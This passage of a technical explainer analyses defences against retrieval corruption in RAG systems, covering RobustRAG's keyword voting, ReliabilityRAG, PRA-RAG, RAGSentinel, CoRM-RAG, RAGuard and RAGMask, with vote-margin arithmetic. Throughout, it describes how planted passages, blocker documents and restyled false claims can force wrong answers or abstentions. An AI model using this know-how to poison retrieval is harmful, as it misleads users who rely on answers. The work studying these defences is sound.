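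Goldwasser and colleagues prove one limit on rejections of altered inputs. Suppose the learner rejects 5% of normal inputs. Among inputs that are at most three times as common in the test data as in normal data, the rejected ones can make up at most 15% of the test data. This limit could protect questions whose contexts still look ordinary after an attack, but it doesn't help against a blocker document full of gibberish, because such contexts almost never occur in normal data.

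## Which defences limit both wrong answers and forced abstentions?

A defence can limit both wrong answers and forced abstentions by having the model read each retrieved passage separately and then comparing the answers. A planted passage then affects only the answer drawn from it, whether it contains a false claim or a reason to refuse. This works only when genuine passages that answer the question clearly outnumber planted ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach with a system called RobustRAG. Most later defences have been tested only against attacks meant to produce wrong answers.

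### How RobustRAG contains a planted passage

RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, usually of one passage each, and the model answers from each group separately. With ten groups and one planted passage, the attacker can affect only one of the ten answers.

For a multiple-choice question, the system then takes a majority vote. Correct answers to an open question may use different words, so RobustRAG counts keywords instead:

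1. The model answers from each passage, or replies "I don't know" if the passage contains nothing relevant.
2. The system discards the "I don't know" replies and counts the n that remain.
3. It extracts keywords from those replies and counts each keyword at most once per reply.
4. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least min(αn, β). In the tests with short answers, α was 0.2 and β was 3.
5. The model answers the question from these keywords alone, without seeing any passages.

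Suppose five honest passages lead to the answer "Tami Lynn", one planted passage leads to "Anne Archer", and the other four lead to "I don't know". Then n is 6 and the threshold is 1.2, so "Anne Archer", with a count of 1, drops out. A blocker document does even less damage, because the model never reads it alongside the honest passages and it can turn only one reply into "I don't know".

Discarding these replies can let a planted passage determine the answer when the evidence is missing. If nine honest passages lead to "I don't know" and a planted one names Anne Archer, n is 1 and the threshold is 0.2. The false name becomes the only keyword, and the final prompt contains no instruction to abstain, so RobustRAG would probably repeat the red-aircraft story.

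For longer answers, RobustRAG can combine the passages one token at a time. It adds up the probabilities the model gives each next token after reading each group of passages. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage can change the gap between two tokens' totals by at most 1. If the gap is too small, the system uses the token the model would write without any passages.

### What the certificate means

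RobustRAG's certificate applies to one test question at a time. Given the honest passages and a corruption budget, a procedure finds every keyword list an attacker could produce and generates the model's answer to each. It certifies the question only if every answer contains the correct one. An abstention doesn't contain the correct answer, so the certificate rules out forced abstentions as well as wrong answers, even against an attacker who knows the whole system.

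With Mistral-7B, ten passages and an attack budget of one, the keyword method correctly answered 71% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a dataset about current events, when nobody attacked. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly. Xiang and colleagues certified that the keyword method would answer at least 38% correctly under any attack within that budget, while ordinary RAG had no such guarantee. Under two real attacks, the keyword method's accuracy was 72%, although 15% of its responses gave the attacker's answer.

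On a multiple-choice version of the questions, where a simple vote is enough, accuracy was 81% and certified accuracy was 71%. The much smaller gap suggests that a large part of the difficulty of certification comes from combining free-form answers.

A developer can't certify a live question, because the procedure needs the correct answer and passages known to be honest. The test also counts a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, even next to a false one. The published procedure considers only keywords that appear in honest replies, so it can miss a keyword that comes only from a planted passage. If four honest passages produce one answer and a planted passage produces another, n is 5 and the threshold is exactly 1, so the planted keyword survives too. Unless the software used in the experiments checks for this case separately, the 38% may be too high.

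### How large a lead should the system require?

A voting system can also abstain when the vote is close. Suppose that, without an attack, the correct answer has c votes and the most popular wrong answer has r. The attacker can change b votes, and the system answers only if the top answer leads by at least m votes.

The attacker does most damage by moving b votes from the correct answer to the wrong one. This reduces the correct answer's lead from c − r to c − r − 2b, provided that it had at least b votes to lose. The attacker can then force a wrong answer when

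c − r ≤ 2b − m

and can prevent a correct answer, at least by forcing an abstention, when

c − r < m + 2b.

With b = 1 and m = 3, a lead of 7 to 2 shrinks to 6 to 3 at worst, so the system still answers correctly. A lead of 6 to 2 can shrink to 5 to 3, in which case the system abstains. The table shows the worst an attacker with one vote can do under three rules.

| Votes without an attack | Lead of 1 required | Lead of 3 required | Lead of 5 required |
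|---|---|---|---|
| 7 right, 2 wrong | correct answer | correct answer | forced abstention |
| 6 right, 2 wrong | correct answer | forced abstention | abstains anyway |
| 5 right, 4 wrong | forced wrong answer | abstains anyway | abstains anyway |
| 4 right, 5 wrong | wrong anyway | forced wrong answer | abstains anyway |

Raising m protects more questions from wrong answers but exposes more to forced abstention. If m is 2b + 1, the attacker can't force a wrong answer on any question where the correct answer at least ties. But avoiding forced abstention then requires a lead of 4b + 1 votes. That is five votes when b is 1, nine when b is 2, and 13 when b is 3, which is impossible with ten passages.

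Wrong answers and forced abstentions both become more likely as b, the number of planted passages that reach the top k, increases. Reducing b is the only change considered here that makes both less likely.

### What later defences add

Five later defences choose or filter passages in other ways. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for the largest set of passages that don't contradict one another. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compare numerical representations of the passages and favour those close to the majority. CoRM-RAG, from *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), scores each passage and abstains if none scores high enough. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) removes each passage in turn to see how the answer changes.

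| Defence | Main assumption | Planted passages the proof allows, of ten | What the proof covers | Tested on forced abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityRAG | Planted answers contradict honest ones | 2 | Planted passages probably won't reach the final prompt | No |
| PRA-RAG | Most small sets of passages are clean | 1 | A limit on how far the combined embedding moves | Yes |
| RAGSentinel | Honest passages are a majority and resemble one another | 4 | No planted passage reaches the final prompt | No |
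| CoRM-RAG | The scoring model recognises strong evidence | No proof | – | No |
| RAGuard | Removing a planted passage changes the answer most | No proof | – | No |

The figure for PRA-RAG assumes that it compares sets of three passages, as in its main experiments.

### Keeping the passages that agree

Like RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG first generates a separate answer from each passage. A classifier trained to recognise contradictions then compares every pair of answers. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the model uses those passages together to write its final answer. If two sets are equally large, the system chooses the one with the higher-ranked passages.

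With a perfect classifier, this keeps exactly the honest passages whenever they are a majority. With an imperfect one, the theorem applies when at most a fifth of the passages are planted. The chance of failure then shrinks as the number of passages grows, but the classifier also has to become more accurate. With ten passages, two of them planted, it must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers no more than about 6% of the time. With 100 passages, the limit is about 0.6%. The classifier that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on standard tests and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. Those figures count every kind of mistake, so they aren't directly comparable with the limits, but they suggest little margin for error.

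In the experiments, ReliabilityRAG resisted false facts and injected instructions better than earlier defences and stayed accurate without an attack. Both kinds of attack were designed to produce a specific output. Shen and colleagues argue that, to do this, a planted passage must lead to an answer that conflicts with those from honest passages.

A refusal such as "I don't know" is compatible with the answer "Tami Lynn", so the classifier would probably find no contradiction and leave the blocker document in the largest set. The model would then receive it alongside the honest passages, as in an undefended system. Dropping every passage that leads to "I don't know", as RobustRAG does, would remove many such documents, but it might miss passages like DEJA's, which lead to vague answers instead of refusals.

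ReliabilityRAG also has no rule for abstaining on a tie. If one honest page and one planted page disagree, it keeps the higher-ranked page and answers from it.

### Looking for a majority in the embeddings

PRA-RAG retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible sets of three. It represents each set by the embeddings of its passages and finds the set that lies closest to more than half of the others. It then averages that set's three embeddings, giving more weight to the passages most similar to the question, and the model answers from this average.

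If one of the eight passages is planted, 35 of the 56 sets are clean. If two are planted, only 20 are clean, which is not a majority, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The main experiments used one planted passage.

The guarantee limits the angle by which planted text can move the combined embedding. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, under an attack that planted false answers, this limit averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. From a limit this wide, we can infer little about whether the model will answer correctly. To conclude that the chosen set is clean, Tan and colleagues also have to assume that sets containing a planted passage lie clearly apart from most clean sets.

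The experiments are more informative, because they include blocker documents. Across six models and three datasets, PRA-RAG answered an average of 53% of questions correctly with a blocker present and 54% without an attack. The blockers succeeded on 0–8% of questions. Tan and colleagues didn't report how an undefended system handled the same blockers, so it's unclear how much of this resistance came from the defence. PRA-RAG also lost some accuracy when there was no attack. On Natural Questions, Vicuna-7B's accuracy fell from 67% with ordinary RAG to 53% with PRA-RAG, although Mistral-7B's fell by only one point.

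RAGSentinel uses a separate model to filter the passages. It adds each passage to the question and records how this model's activations change. After subtracting the average change, it finds a central point that a minority of outliers can't move far, then discards the passages whose changes point away from it. At most half of the passages reach the model that writes the answer.

The method's theorem requires planted passages to lie far from honest ones. Because the method subtracts the average change, the required distance is large. If one passage in ten is planted, it must lie more than eleven times as far from the average as the two most different honest passages lie from each other. Honest pages on one subject vary in length, detail and focus, so few real searches are likely to meet this condition.

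The experiments also suggest the theorem's conditions often don't hold. The theorem allows four planted passages out of ten, but with about four, RAGSentinel began to give the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. With a single planted passage, it gave the attacker's answer at most 11% of the time across three models, three datasets and three attacks. An attacker who knew the method but couldn't query the filtering model did only slightly better.

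Quan and colleagues ran RobustRAG on the same questions. The table shows results for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions with one planted passage. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Defence | Right | Attacker's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 40% | 7% |
| RobustRAG | 69% | 11% | 20% |
| RAGSentinel | 63% | 4% | 33% |

RAGSentinel gave fewer false answers chosen by the attacker, but also fewer correct answers. Responses in the last column could be abstentions or other mistakes, and the published results don't separate the two. The split can change which defence has the lower average loss. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for an abstention, RAGSentinel's average loss would be 0.11 and RobustRAG's 0.15 if all of these responses were abstentions. If they were all mistakes, RAGSentinel's would be 0.37 and RobustRAG's 0.31.

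### Abstaining when no passage is strong enough

CoRM-RAG is the only one of the five later systems with an explicit rule for when to abstain. Its designers took questions with known answers and rewrote each one in five misleading ways, for example by implying that Michelangelo painted the *Mona Lisa*. They recorded how often a model still answered correctly when given each passage, then trained a small scoring model to predict that rate. In use, the system discards passages that score below a threshold and abstains if none are left.

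Liu and colleagues tested it on 3,610 questions rewritten in similar ways. It answered 52.6% correctly when it had to answer everything. When it answered only the 80% of questions with the best evidence, 62.0% of its answers were right, and at 50% this rose to 78.0%. Per 100 questions, that gives:

| Answer rate | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52.6 | 47.4 | 0 |
| 80% | 49.6 | 30.4 | 20 |
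| 50% | 39.0 | 11.0 | 50 |

The first 20 abstentions prevented 17 wrong answers and lost three correct ones. The next 30 prevented about 19 wrong answers and lost about 11 correct ones.

These results concern misleading questions, not planted passages. The scoring model learned which passages keep a model answering correctly when the question is misleading. A planted passage that firmly states a false answer might have the same features and also pass the threshold.

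The rule offers some protection against forced abstention. Adding a planted passage can't lower the score of an honest one, so the system won't abstain at this stage unless the attacker pushes every strong honest passage out of the 100 candidates. But a planted passage that passes the threshold could still cause the model to refuse when writing the answer.

### When several pages repeat one source

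All of the voting guarantees assume a limit on the number of passages that an attacker controls, but pages often copy from one another. Suppose the vote is 7 to 2 for the correct answer, and four of the seven pages republished the same news agency story. An attacker who gets a false correction into that one story changes four votes. The count becomes 3 to 6, and a system that requires a lead of 3 gives the wrong answer.

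A developer could count the four copies as one vote. Without an attack, the vote would then be 4 to 2, and the system would abstain because the lead is only 2. The original lead of five votes made the system look safer than it was, but counting the copies once prevents a possible wrong answer by causing a needless abstention.

Merging copies can even favour the attacker. News sites usually republish agency stories nearly word for word, so software can easily match them. An attacker can use a language model to write the same false claim in five styles, then post each version on a separate site. A filter that compares wording would merge the honest pages and count the planted ones separately. A better rule would trace each claim to its original evidence and give no extra weight to pages that don't cite any. That would take more searching, and many honest pages don't cite their sources either.

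### When only one honest page has the answer

If only one honest passage supports the correct answer and the rest produce "I don't know", the vote is 1 to 0. No margin protects this question, because even m = 1 requires a lead of 3 to survive one changed vote. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and don't try to certify such questions.

The developer has to choose whether the system can answer from one source or needs at least two. Requiring two would have stopped the single red-aircraft page from determining the answer, as long as the system didn't discard the "I don't know" replies and lower its threshold. But the system would also abstain on every topic that only one honest page covers, and an attacker could get around the requirement by publishing a second page.

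RAGuard has particular trouble with a lone honest source. It generates one answer from all five passages and five more, each with a different passage left out. It scores each passage by how much the answer changes without it, raising the score further if the model becomes more certain. In its main configuration, it always removes the top-scoring passage. Suppose one honest passage names Tami Lynn and the other four are irrelevant. Removing the honest passage changes the answer from "Tami Lynn" to "I don't know", while removing any other changes nothing. RAGuard would therefore discard the only useful passage and abstain, even without an attacker.

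Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can remove the most informative passage and can miss two planted passages with the same false claim, since the answer stays the same when only one is removed. On Natural Questions, RAGuard reduced the measured success of false-answer attacks to zero, but the attacks had succeeded at most 10% of the time without it. Each test condition included only 33 to 190 questions that the attacker could target, so zero observed successes is still compatible with a true success rate of about 1.6% for 190 questions and about 9% for 33. Kumar and colleagues exclude jamming, which they define as flooding a database with irrelevant text to crowd out useful passages.

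### When the answer needs several passages

Reading passages separately fails if no passage contains the whole answer. To find out where the director of a certain film was born, a model might need one page that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. If it reads each page alone, it will answer "I don't know" both times. A planted page that claims to answer the whole question may then supply the only answer that gets counted.

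Quan and colleagues' results for RobustRAG fit this explanation. Without an attack, RobustRAG lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 73% to 57% on HotpotQA, whose questions need two passages. One planted passage produced the attacker's answer 30% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 11% on Natural Questions.

Larger groups help only a little. If a system divides ten passages into random pairs, the two passages needed for the answer end up together only one time in nine. With two groups of five, they end up together four times in nine, but a single planted passage then affects half the votes. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and defending each separately. An attacker would then have several questions to target, and one false intermediate answer could spoil the final one.

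Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, criticise RobustRAG for needing many passages that are each sufficient alone, and a separate model call for each. They defend the retriever instead. RAGMask hides short stretches of each retrieved passage and measures how much the passage's similarity to the question falls. If hiding a stretch causes a large drop, RAGMask deletes it, then ranks the passages again. This can remove a copy of the question that an attacker inserted to improve a passage's ranking. The model can still read the remaining passages together, so the method suits questions that need several. RAGMask does not stop a planted passage that ranks highly without such a stretch.

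### When the attacker holds the majority

Once planted passages outnumber useful honest ones, these defences can help the attacker. If six of ten passages support the same false answer and four support the true one, ReliabilityRAG keeps the six and removes the four. An undefended model would have received passages supporting both answers and might have abstained. RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when half of the passages are planted.

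An attacker can force abstentions by controlling only a minority of the passages. Suppose all seven passages support the correct answer and the system requires a lead of 2 votes to answer. If the attacker replaces three passages, the count becomes 4 to 3 and the system abstains. The attacker would have to replace five to make it answer wrongly, with a count of 2 to 5.

The memory checks described earlier could help in these cases, but they discarded many correct answers.

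### Can provenance and reputation settle the question?

Information about where a passage came from can help even when most passages are planted, provided the attacker can't fake that information. ReliabilityRAG uses search rank to break ties and can use weights such as citation counts or PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it. Shen and colleagues argue that high ranks are hard to fake because search engine companies have been fighting manipulation for more than two decades. Xiang and colleagues, however, ignore ranks and timestamps because attackers can manipulate both.

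The right choice probably depends on the topic. A planted page has to outrank many established pages on a popular topic, but may have no competition on an obscure one. Attackers can also exploit a site's reputation by posting there, as Guerra and colleagues did with a well-established domain. A reputation score should therefore depend on who can publish on a site and who checks their work, not only on how well known the site is.

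In the earlier two-answer example, an archive passage justified 0.88 confidence and a forum passage 0.63. If the passages' errors are independent, each passage's weight should be proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the confidence it justifies. This gives about 2.0 for the archive passage and 0.53 for the forum passage, so one archive passage should outweigh three forum passages but not four.

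Weighting sources by reputation protects against many weak sources but makes one strong source more dangerous. Suppose archive passages have a weight of 4 and forum passages have a weight of 1, and one archive passage and two forum passages support the correct answer.

| What the attacker does | Equal votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Adds four false forum passages | 3 right, 4 wrong | 6 right, 4 wrong |
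| Alters the archive passage | 2 right, 1 wrong | 2 right, 4 wrong |

In the margin formulas, b then has to stand for the total weight that the attacker might control, not the number of passages.

Provenance is most useful when one source has authority over the fact. A safety regulator's website can settle whether a product is under recall, even if many other pages contradict it. Provenance also helps against forced abstention. If a system refuses to answer after reading all the passages, it could try again with only the regulator's page and answer if that page is sufficient. A passage planted to force a refusal would then have no effect unless the attacker could edit the regulator's site.

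For many questions, no source has an established reputation. New websites, local newspapers and individual experts may have little measurable reputation even when they are the first to report something. A system that requires reputable sources would abstain on those questions until a better-known site repeats the story.
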